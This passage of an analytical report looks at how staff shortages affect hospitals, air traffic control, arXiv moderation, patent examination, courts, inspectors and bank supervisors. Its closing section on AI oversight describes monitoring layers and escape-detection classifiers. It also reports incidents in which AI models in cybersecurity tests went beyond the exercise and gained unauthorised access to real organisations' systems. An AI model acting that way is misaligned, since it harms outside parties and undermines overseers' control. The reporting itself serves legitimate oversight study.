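| Losing nurses increases deaths in nursing homes | Friedrich and Hackmann | Causal, but from one country, with an uncertain size |
| Losing nurses increases deaths in hospitals | Schlenker found an increase; Friedrich and Hackmann did not | Causal designs with conflicting results |
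| Patients die more often when a ward has fewer registered nurses than usual | Griffiths and colleagues; Zaranko and colleagues | Correlation, probably causal in part |
| Patients die more often when hospitals are unusually full | Kuntz and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | Correlation, without staffing data |
| The danger begins at a particular threshold | Kuntz and colleagues for occupancy; mixed results for nurse staffing | Plausible, but its location is uncertain |
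| Controller shortages increase near misses or accidents | National counts; Öztürk's study | Unknown |

Controller shortages could still be harmful despite the "Unknown" in the last row, because national totals could hide a sizeable effect. Nobody outside the FAA has been able to run the kind of comparison that Griffiths and colleagues made. It would require matching the events the FAA's radar system detects with records of which positions were open and how long each controller had been working, then comparing short-staffed and fully staffed days at the same facility.

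## Surge plans, traffic limits and minimum staffing rules

In most of the cases so far, the people doing the work decided what to drop, often within seconds and while already overloaded. Managers and lawmakers can also decide in advance which standards to relax as demand grows, limit how much work comes in, or set a minimum number of staff. Someone needs the authority to start each of these measures, and some outlast the emergency that prompted them.

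### Three levels of surge in hospitals

Surge capacity is a hospital's ability to treat many more patients than usual. According to the review *Surge Capacity and Capability*, planners have divided it into three levels since 2009. The definitions below follow *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, with typical changes added:

| Level | Definition | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
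| Conventional | Space, staff and supplies match daily practice | Managers open empty beds and call in a few off-duty staff |
| Contingency | They differ from daily practice, with little or no effect on care | Managers postpone elective operations, borrow staff from other units and shorten documentation |
| Crisis | Care falls below the usual standard but is the best possible in the circumstances | Nurses take far more patients than usual, and specialists supervise staff with less training |

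Suppose an intensive care unit normally has ten nurses for 20 patients. If 24 patients arrive, two off-duty nurses can come in, so each nurse still has two patients. At 30 patients, managers postpone elective operations and borrow three nurses from the surgical recovery room. The ratio is unchanged, but the borrowed nurses are working in an unfamiliar unit. At 45 patients, there is nobody left to borrow, and each nurse has three patients.

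A hospital's own managers can usually make the contingency changes. Crisis care raises legal and ethical questions, such as who gets the last ventilator, so in the United States the decision to allow it usually involves the state government. The Institute of Medicine recommended that state and local officials, ambulance services and health care organisations plan for crisis care, according to *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021).

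Much of the harm at the contingency level falls on patients whose operations are postponed. Shorter documentation does less obvious harm, because it removes some of the records that managers would later need to find out what staff left undone. The levels are also based on the assumption that demand will fall again. A hospital that borrows staff and postpones operations for two years has a chronic shortage, whatever level its managers report.

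### What happened in the pandemic

*Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (Kadri, Sun, Lawandi and colleagues, 2021) examined 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, the study divided the COVID-19 caseload, weighted by severity, by the hospital's number of beds before the pandemic. It then ranked these hospital-months and compared patients' odds of dying or being discharged to hospice, adjusted for differences in risk, with the odds in the less busy half.

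| How busy the hospital was that month | Odds of death or hospice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 11% higher | 1% to 23% |
| 75th to 90th | 24% higher | 12% to 38% |
| 90th to 95th | 42% higher | 27% to 60% |
| 95th to 99th | 59% higher | 41% to 80% |
| Above the 99th | 100% higher | 69% to 138% |

Doubling the odds would raise a patient's risk from 15% to about 26%. More than half of the patients were in hospitals in the busiest tenth. Kadri and colleagues estimated that surges might account for 23% of the deaths (confidence interval roughly 14% to 32%).

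Treatment improved over those months, but the link between surge and death was stronger from June to August than from March to May. During the delta wave the next year, surges in 620 US hospitals were associated with more deaths in all four types of hospital studied, from small ones with a single intensive care unit to those with the most advanced life support (ACP Hospitalist, *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave*, 2024). A high volume of patients was also independently associated with more COVID-19 deaths at a large hospital in northern Italy (Soria, Galimberti and colleagues, *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, 2021).

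Some of this excess may have come from the disease rather than the strain on hospitals. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* followed more than 7,000 patients from August 2020 to May 2021. Their adjusted risk of death rose during the winter surge and returned to its earlier level in spring. The hospitals had received extra resources, which may have helped, but patients had also been sicker on arrival during the surge. Kadri and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk but couldn't rule out remaining differences in how sick they were. They also measured patients per bed without knowing how many staff were at work.

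Infections that patients caught in hospital also increased. Weiner-Lastinger, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on healthcare-associated infections in 2020*, analysed reports from US hospitals to a national surveillance system. In the last quarter of 2020, the ratio of actual to expected bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) was 47% higher than a year earlier. Infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* declined. In a follow-up, *Continued increases in the incidence of healthcare-associated infection*, Lastinger, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) found that several types of infection were again above pre-pandemic levels in 2021, especially in the quarters with the most COVID-19 admissions.

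Preventing central line infections takes routine work, such as changing dressings and checking each day whether the patient still needs the line. Nurses tend to skip such tasks, so missed care is a plausible cause, but the infection reports don't record what staff omitted.

In Ontario and Alberta, deaths within 30 days rose significantly with surge among COVID-19 patients, but not among patients hospitalized with any of five other conditions (*Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*). Hospitals may have protected these patients by cancelling other work, or the harm may have been too small to detect.

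Surgery in the United States followed a different pattern. In the first wave, deaths after urgent and emergency operations rose more in hospitals with the heaviest COVID-19 burden than in those with a light one, with odds 59% higher for urgent operations and 40% higher for emergency ones (*Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality*). There was no such increase after elective operations, but the estimate ranged from 34% lower odds to 33% higher. Postponing operations could have left enough staff to care safely for the remaining elective patients, or surgeons may equally have gone ahead only with the healthier ones.

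A surge plan also depends on someone noticing the surge. The US health department's summary of the study by Kadri and colleagues suggests that many hospitals were in crisis conditions that were not widely recognised. The NIH, which funded the study, proposed that hospitals track their own surge levels so they can divert patients and ask for help sooner. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

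### Reducing flights to match the controllers

Hospitals can postpone planned operations, but they must treat emergencies such as heart attacks as they arrive. Air traffic managers have more control over demand because an aircraft that has not taken off can wait. When a facility is short of controllers, the FAA can hold departures on the ground, reroute flights or increase the space between them. On the morning of November 23, 2026, it stopped departures at Chicago O'Hare because of staffing, and within about 40 minutes delays averaged 15 minutes and were expected to grow, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Temporarily Grounded Departures at O'Hare Citing Staffing Shortfall* (2026). O'Hare's tower had a third more controllers than its standard in fiscal 2024, but exceeding the standard for a year does not guarantee enough controllers on a given morning. The shortage may also have been at another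 facility that handles O'Hare's flights.

Traffic restrictions also carry some risk. An independent panel that reviewed US aviation safety in 2023 warned that rerouting aircraft or putting them in holding patterns requires abrupt changes and extra communication, which create more chances for mistakes (Government Executive's *Overtime, staffing shortages and shutdowns to blame for recent air safety issues*). Keeping aircraft at the gate avoids much of this risk, so restrictions are safer when managers decide on them before departure.

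#### New York's temporary relief

The limits around New York have lasted for years. At the city's busiest airports, an airline needs permission, called a slot, to take off or land at a particular time. It normally loses a slot it uses less than 80% of the time, so it has a reason to schedule flights even when controllers can't handle them on time. Since summer 2023, the FAA has let airlines hand back some slots temporarily without losing them.

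The reason was a shortage of controllers at the approach control facility that handles New York's traffic. In July 2025 it had 123 certified controllers against a target of 226, or 54%, and the FAA said it would need at least 70% to handle the area's full traffic efficiently (FAA's *Staffing-Related Relief Concerning Operations at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport* (2025)). The agency projected that without the relief, flights would increase by 9% to 11% over summer 2022 and minutes of delay by 53% to 65%. These are model forecasts, but they fit the earlier queueing example, in which a small change in spare capacity had a large effect on waiting.

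Airlines had asked for the relief to continue through summer 2027. The FAA extended it only to October 2026 and said it did not expect to grant more broad relief after that. In June 2026, with 129 certified controllers in place, it extended the relief again, to October 30, 2027 (AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*). The facility had gained six certified controllers in about 11 months. It would need 30 more to reach 70%, which would take more than four years at that pace, although the 76 trainees it had in 2025 could shorten that time.

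Controllers in Philadelphia now handle approaches to Newark, where the FAA limits scheduled flights to 36 arrivals and 36 departures an hour for most of the day. The limit runs until October 2027.

These limits leave passengers with fewer flights and probably higher fares, though the FAA has asked airlines to use larger aircraft. Airlines have less reason to object to the slot relief, since it lets them fly less without losing valuable slots to competitors. A restriction can easily become permanent when the shortage that caused it persists and the companies it affects are content with it.

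Nav Canada's experience suggests delays can ease before staffing fully recovers. It was still short of controllers in November 2026, but its chief executive said delays due to air traffic had fallen 85% between mid-2025 and summer 2026 (BNN Bloomberg).

#### The 2025 government shutdown

The US government shutdown in autumn 2025, which began after Congress failed to agree on funding, led to a much shorter restriction. Controllers worked without pay from October 3. More of them stayed away, and facilities reported more often that they were too short-staffed to operate normally. The FAA calls these reports staffing triggers. On November 6 the agency announced that airlines would have to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports, starting the next day.

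The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required a 4% cut in flights on November 7, rising in steps to 10% a week later. The agency's existing legal power over US airspace allowed it to issue the order without a vote in Congress. Large airlines faced a fine of up to $75,000 for every flight over the limit. The order also allowed commercial space launches only at night.

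The order listed services that controllers at short-staffed facilities could refuse. Most were for pilots flying by sight rather than on instruments, such as help from radar, information about other traffic and practice approaches. Controllers could also refuse parachute flights. A controller under pressure therefore didn't have to decide alone which requests to turn down. But the list also included the test flights needed to bring broken navigation equipment back into service. Postponing these flights saves work now but leaves the equipment out of use for longer, the trade-off that Repenning and Sterman described in factories.

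The cuts never reached 10%. The shutdown ended on November 12, and as staffing recovered the FAA held the cut at 6%, then reduced it to 3% and lifted it on November 17 (FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025)). In another announcement, the FAA said staffing triggers had fallen from a record 81 on November 8 to one on November 16, and mentioned reports that airlines had broken the limits. The cuts were expected to affect hundreds of thousands of passengers at short notice (DW (2025)).

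The fall in triggers shows that controllers came back to work, but not that fewer flights made flying safer, because triggers count staff shortages rather than dangerous events. The FAA's orders cite voluntary safety reports and signs of stress in its data, but give no incident rates from before and during the cuts. Even with those rates, ten days would be far too short to detect a change in serious runway incursions.

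### arXiv's limit on papers

Document reviewers can also limit demand, much as an AI company could delay a release until its testers are ready. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to reject papers that don't meet its standards. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when the submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

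*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that, from October 1, 2026, each person may submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Previously, moderators used their own judgement to restrict people who submitted unusually many. AI tools had made it easy to write papers quickly, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

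In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day because October has an extra day. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so there is no sign in the total that the limit slowed them.

A limit like this might not reduce the total because it doesn't affect people who submit one or two papers a month, and their number can keep growing. It also applies only to the person submitting, and a blogger, telescoper (2026), expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. But one month of data is weak evidence, and the total is an incomplete test of the limit. If the limit stopped a few people from sending dozens of poor papers each, moderators could have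 less work even as submissions rose.

Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv, by limiting submissions, had tied the pace of published science to the time its volunteer moderators could spare. Researchers who use AI well may now produce good results much faster, but the limit applies equally to them and to people who submit junk. Rejected papers also count towards it. Supporters could answer that the moderators' time was already limited, and that without a cap the most prolific submitters used most of it.

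Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a policy for AI-assisted authors, but gave no end date. Gault reports that in the preceding year arXiv also stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established one, and introduced year-long bans for submitting careless AI-written work. If submissions keep growing, arXiv will have little reason to lift any of these restrictions.

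### Minimum nurse ratios

Surge plans and limits on demand respond to a shortage that has already occurred, while legal minimum staffing ratios are meant to prevent one. California's legislature required such ratios for nurses in 1999, and they took effect in 2004. They limited a nurse in intensive care to two patients and a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward to six, then five from 2005.

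Hospitals hired more nurses, but the benefits for patients are disputed. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) found that staffing improved at hospitals that had been below the new minimum, but that pressure sores and deaths after treatable complications did not fall any more there than at other Californian hospitals.

*California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (Mark, Harless and colleagues, 2013) found that deaths after complications fell more at some Californian hospitals than at hospitals in other states, but infections from medical care rose more at some. Nurses seem to have benefited from the law. *California's nurse-to-patient ratio law and occupational injury* (Leigh, Markis and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the law reduced injuries and illnesses among registered nurses by about 32%.

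Stronger evidence comes from Queensland, Australia. From July 2016, a state law required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse on day shifts and seven at night on many of their wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the law did not cover.

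Between 2016 and 2018, the odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). They rose by 7% in the hospitals without ratios, but this increase was not statistically significant. Readmissions increased only in the hospitals without ratios. Stays became 9% shorter with ratios and 5% shorter without.

McHugh and colleagues estimate that the extra nurses cost about A$33 million over two years, and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$69 million. The savings are less certain than the cost, because an empty bed saves money only if the hospital closes it or uses it for someone who needs it. The government also chose which hospitals to include, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the improvement. Still, the result agrees with studies from ordinary times that link fewer registered nurses to more deaths.

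It is unclear why the two places differ. The Queensland study counted deaths directly, while the main Californian studies used narrower measures of safety. Staffing was also changing in hospitals outside California, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate.

Opponents raise several objections to fixed ratios:

- **They ignore how ill patients are.** Five recovering patients may need less care than three unstable ones. Laws can allow for this by requiring more nurses when patients are sicker, as California's rules do.
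- **They are expensive.** Reiter, Harless and colleagues (2012), in *Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation and the Financial Performance of California Hospitals*, found that operating costs rose and margins fell at some groups of hospitals compared with those in other states.
- **They can shift the work.** A hospital might pay for more nurses by employing fewer assistants, and then nurses have to do the assistants' work.
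- **They don't create nurses.** If a ward has five nurses, a limit of four patients each allows 20 patients. If 24 need beds, four must wait, perhaps in a crowded emergency department.

The last objection applies to any minimum staffing rule. When staff are scarce, the rule works by limiting demand, and it improves safety overall only if the people turned away have somewhere safe to go.

Unlike a surge plan, a minimum staffing ratio stays in force after an emergency, but governments may suspend it during one. In December 2020, California let hospitals apply for temporary waivers that allowed intensive care nurses to take three patients instead of two. The state ended these waivers in early 2021, as admissions fell. The staff shortage had led the state to relax the minimum when patients were most at risk, but the exception was formal and temporary.

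### Do planned cuts work better than improvised ones?

None of these studies compares organisations that cut back according to a plan with organisations that improvised. The pandemic studies record how full hospitals were, but not whether managers had a surge plan, when they put it into effect or whether staff followed it. Queensland's law was a decision made in advance, but it also brought in more nurses, and the extra nurses alone could explain the improvement.

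The case for planning therefore depends mainly on evidence about what overloaded people do without a plan. Laboratory studies suggest that they favour easy or noticeable tasks, and observers in hospitals found that staff rarely report what they skip. A written list of what to skip could correct both problems if the tasks were chosen well. A poor list would repeat the same mistake everywhere it was used, as the FAA's might have if test flights had stopped for months. Plans can also come late. The FAA announced its schedule of the 2025 cuts to airlines more than a month after controllers' pay had stopped.

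arXiv could provide a rough test, because on a known date it replaced moderators' individual decisions with one rule for everybody. If it published how long papers had waited before and after October 1, and how many good ones moderators had turned away, outsiders could see whether the rule did better than the moderators' own judgement.

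## How short-handed inspectors, examiners and courts behave

A patent examiner who runs out of time still has to decide whether to grant the patent, whereas a nurse in the same position leaves part of the work undone. The examiner's decision then depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens to a case if the reviewer does nothing or has no time to object. For example, a restaurant gets a clean report if the food inspector writes nothing down, and a trial court's ruling stands if the appeals court finds no error.

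Overstretched reviewers might let the default outcome stand more often, because that is usually less work than objecting. Unlike patients on a ward short of nurses, the people being checked could also make things worse by taking advantage of the shortage. For example, a bank that notices its examiners have gone can start making riskier loans.

Studies of several kinds of reviewers can be used to test both ideas. Only some of these studies involve missing staff. The others examine people who had less time per case or more cases to handle, conditions that a shortage also creates for the remaining staff.

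### Patents granted for lack of time

US law presumes that a patent application is valid. To refuse one, an examiner has to search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and explain in writing why the invention doesn't qualify. An examination takes 19 hours on average, and an examiner who can't justify a refusal in the time available is expected to grant the patent.

Suppose 40 out of 100 applications don't deserve a patent. With 20 hours for each application, examiners find good grounds to refuse 30 of the 40, so they grant 70 patents. With 10 hours, they find grounds to refuse only 20, so they grant 80. The 10 extra patents should all have been refused. If examiners had to justify every grant instead of every refusal, less time would lead to more wrongful refusals.

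Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), tested this question on about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards. They used the patent office's pay system, in which each promotion cuts the time an examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, examiners get 45.1 hours on the lowest grade studied and 23.4 on the highest. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive easier ones.

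Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners' decisions at different grades. The share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between the lowest grade and the highest, depending on how the analysis treats years of experience. The average grant rate for all examiners was 68%. Promoted examiners also seemed to search less, since they contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed on the patents they granted.

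Patent examiners cut back most on obviousness rejections, the slowest kind. An examiner needs only one earlier document to show that an invention isn't new, but showing that it is obvious usually means combining several documents and arguing that a skilled person would have done the same. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and this share fell by about five percentage points between the lowest and highest examiner grades. Other kinds of rejection levelled off but did not decline.

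The additional patents appear to be weaker ones. Many inventors also apply in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices accepted 44% of the US patents in this group, but those from the highest-grade examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be accepted than those from the lowest-grade. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, rushed examiners' rejections are no more likely to be appealed than other examiners' rejections. That suggests rushed examiners' mistakes are mostly granting patents they should have rejected.

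The main objection is that promotion to senior grades also lets examiners sign off their own decisions, so they may grant more patents because nobody is checking them. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Supervisors may still have relaxed their checks informally. Examiners who stayed at one grade long enough began to grant fewer patents again, perhaps because they were learning to work within the shorter time.

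The patent office has left most of its time allowances for examining applications unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010. Frakes and Wasserman argue that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Jotwell reports their estimate that the extra work would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs.

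### Fewer reversals in crowded courts

Appeals judges have a similar reason to uphold a trial court's ruling. One of them, Ruggero Aldisert, warned that overloaded courts would uphold some rulings they should reverse, because a reversal requires a time-consuming written opinion. Reversal rates had fallen for decades as caseloads grew, but the kinds of cases had changed too, so the decline was weak evidence that he was right.

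Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a better test. In 2002, the US attorney general promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals. The board began letting single members uphold deportation orders without giving reasons. Its output soon doubled, and many more of the people who lost went on to the federal appeals courts. Most of their cases went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, in the west. Caseloads there rose by more than 40%.

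Huang examined civil appeals on subjects unrelated to immigration, such as contracts and copyright. Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed at least part of the lower court's ruling in about 10% of these appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower, while rates in the other regional courts stayed fairly flat. Because of the immigration cases, roughly a third of the civil appeals that would once have succeeded were now failing.

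An earlier shortage of judges had a similar effect. By spring 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were vacant because the Senate was not confirming replacements. Reversals fell during the shortage and recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics is unlikely to explain this pattern, since the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents rose both when judges left and when new ones joined.

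Huang's data don't show whether the extra affirmances were mistakes. A trial judge has often spent more time on a case than a rushed appeals court can, so deferring to that judge may be sensible. The data also don't identify individual judges or show how the courts' staff handled the cases, so it is unclear where in the process scrutiny weakened.

### Late in the inspector's day

Food inspectors also become less strict when time is short, though the effect is much smaller. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on*. They cited 5.1% fewer when a visit risked running past the end of their usual working day. If the 3.2% drop compounds,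 an inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations on the fourth visit of the day than on the first.

An agency short of inspectors may give each of them more visits per day, which would make both effects more common, but Ibanez and Toffel studied schedules and did not compare agencies with more and fewer staff. Citations are also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because they depend on how many violations there were to find.

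Inspectors also cited more violations at a business when the one they had just visited had poor or worsening compliance. Lack of time doesn't explain this, so some of the variation in inspectors' strictness is unrelated to the default outcome.

Premature sign-off by auditors probably favours the default outcome too, because a company's accounts pass as sound unless an auditor objects to something.

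### When the default is delay

A company can't sell a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a shortage of reviewers should lead to delay. For years, critics complained that the FDA was too slow. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, which are now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

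A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, described in the same article, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that Carpenter admitted some mistakes and published corrected figures, but said the FDA's records also had errors. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, Fierce Healthcare reported.

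Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change them substantially. If five of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They suggest that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions about warning labels and how to manage a drug's risks. A missed deadline is visible to everyone and may bring a quick penalty, but the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear. Repenning and Sterman gave similar reasons why factories neglect maintenance.

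Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected this analysis too in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that it left out obvious factors that could explain the link and that the data still contained clear errors. This dispute makes the drug studies weaker evidence than those on patents and courts. The drug studies also compare only FDA-approved drugs, so they can't show whether deadlines led reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have refused.

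The history of drug review helps explain when a staff shortage produces a backlog and when it produces leniency. Like drug applications, patent applications can wait for years, but each patent examiner has a quota that the patent office checks every two weeks. Appeals judges have to explain overdue opinions to their colleagues. Both examiners and judges are therefore under pressure to close cases, and the quickest way to close one is usually not to object. Where reviewers don't face that pressure, a shortage produces a backlog instead.

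Under orders to clear its backlog in 2002, the Board of Immigration Appeals upheld more deportation orders and often gave no reasons. Because the default was to uphold the immigration judge's decision, faster review meant more leniency towards the judge and a harsher outcome for the person appealing.

More recently the board has fallen behind. In the year to September 2025 it completed over 20% fewer cases than the year before, while new appeals doubled, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The board now has 15 permanent and four temporary members. The fee for an appeal rose from $110 to $1,010 in 2025, which may eventually deter appeals regardless of merit.

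### What banks did when their examiners left

The clearest evidence that people exploit weak supervision comes from US savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which take deposits and traditionally lend to home buyers. In 1983, the regional body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Texas and nearby states was ordered to move from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had sought the office since the 1950s and got it once Arkansas lost influence in Congress.

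Most of the staff refused to move. Bank Director reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department left, and that the two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts. At one thrift a week each, they would have needed nearly five years to visit them all. Hiring was slow, and new staff lacked experience. In 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% across all districts, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche.

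*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared these thrifts with others that followed the same rules but had kept their supervisors. The thrifts that lost supervision made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which left them less able to absorb losses. They became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts. The delay is again the default outcome, because a thrift stays open until somebody closes it.

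In 1986, federal officials brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in an earlier version of their paper that the additional risk-taking then stopped.

The effect of supervision on risk is normally hard to measure. As Manela (2018) pointed out in a discussion of the paper, supervisors may pay more attention to risky banks, and a weak economy could increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. The move to Dallas avoids much of this problem because its causes were political. But the local economy could still explain part of the result, because Texas depended heavily on oil and oil prices collapsed in 1986. Risky lending might have slowed that year even without the extra examiners.

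Two studies of other banks found similar behaviour when supervisors became more distant. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that after a US regulator closed some field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same area. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* found that when examiners stopped visiting during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks far from a supervisor's office took on riskier assets. These studies are about distance rather than staff numbers, but a short-handed regulator may close offices or replace visits with remote checks.

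Behaviour like this makes a shortage more damaging than the missed checks alone would. Suppose examiners normally visit all 100 banks in a district and find serious problems at ten. If they can visit only half, they will miss about five problem banks. But if fewer visits encourage ten more banks to take dangerous risks, there will be 20 problem banks, and examiners will miss about ten.

### Where the two patterns hold

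The default outcome predicts reviewers' behaviour fairly well, but there is much less evidence about how the people being checked respond:

| Who does the checking | What happens if they don't act or object | Effect of less time or fewer staff | Response of those being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | The examiner must grant the patent | More patents granted | Not tested |
| Appeals courts | The lower court's ruling stands | Fewer reversals | No visible change in civil appeals |
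| Immigration appeals board, 2002 | The deportation order stands | More orders upheld during a drive for speed | More appeals to the courts |
| Immigration appeals board, 2025 | The appeal waits | Fewer cases completed | Unknown |
| Food inspectors | The restaurant gets no citation | Slightly fewer citations late in the day | Not tested |
| Drug reviewers | The drug stays off the market | Long waits before deadlines; disputed safety problems after | Companies agreed to pay for faster reviews |
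| Thrift supervisors | The thrift stays open | Fewer examinations and later closures | More risk-taking |

The drug studies fit the first pattern least well, because approval isn't the default when a reviewer misses a deadline. If the disputed finding is right, a target for speed can weaken scrutiny even where the law requires the reviewer's approval before a drug can be sold.

People can exploit weak checking only if they notice it and can change what they do. A thrift's managers know how long it has been since an examiner visited and can approve a risky loan within a day. A restaurant owner probably doesn't know whether a visit is the inspector's first or fourth of the day. Patent applicants can't choose their examiner, but they might file more doubtful applications if they learned that the whole office had become less strict.

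People may not exploit a shortage of judges even when it is well publicised. The number of civil appeals didn't change when the Second Circuit lost judges, although its chief judge declared an emergency. Huang suggests that most litigants didn't know their chances had changed, because recent reversal rates are hard to work out. A lower reversal rate might eventually encourage trial judges to take less care, but Huang did not study that.

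Weaker scrutiny can also make the work under review look better. When reversals fall from 10% to 6%, a reader might conclude that trial judges are making fewer mistakes. The Justice Department has defended recent changes to immigration appeals by saying that people could wait years for a decision that usually upheld the original one. In a public comment, Former Appellate Immigration Judges (2026) called the department's statistics misleading or perhaps entirely false. But even with an accurate count of upheld decisions, no one could tell whether the original judges were nearly always right or the board had too little time to find their errors. To find out, someone with enough time would have to review a sample of the cases again, much as the European and Japanese patent offices did for inventions that US examiners had already approved.

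## Staffing and workload in AI oversight

The people who check AI models make decisions much like those of patent examiners and bank supervisors, but it is far harder to find out how many people do this work. AI companies have published a good deal about how they monitor their models and what they have caught. They rarely publish staff numbers, though, and without them, outsiders can't calculate an oversight team's utilisation.

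### The tasks

Testing starts before a model's release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes static tests, which give a model fixed tasks to measure known risks, and adversarial auditing, which puts the model under stress to see how it behaves. Testers also have to consider whether a model acts differently because it recognises a test.

Once staff or customers are using a model, software does most of the checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for monitoring the company's own use of its models. They are activation probes (which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity), a second model that reviews what the first is doing, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Human responders come last, so their caseload depends on what the four layers pass on.

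The effect of short staffing also depends on what happens while an alert waits for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If nobody is free to look, the task stays stopped, so the delay holds up work without reducing safety. If an alert leaves the model running, unsafe behavior can continue until someone responds.

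When something goes wrong, staff have to investigate it and decide what to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic publishes a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) with each release and a risk report every three to six months, and has begun adding more frequent reports on particular behaviours.

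Governments also test companies' models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. That total included lawyers, economists and administrators, so it doesn't show how many people could test a model.

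Even a small test can create a lot of follow-up work. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI asked an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported the problem on August 4, 2026, and Anthropic published its assessment of the nine transcripts 80 days later. Nobody has said how many hours of work were done in that time.

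### Searching 481 million transcripts

The best public figures on workload come from a search Anthropic carried out in summer 2026. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

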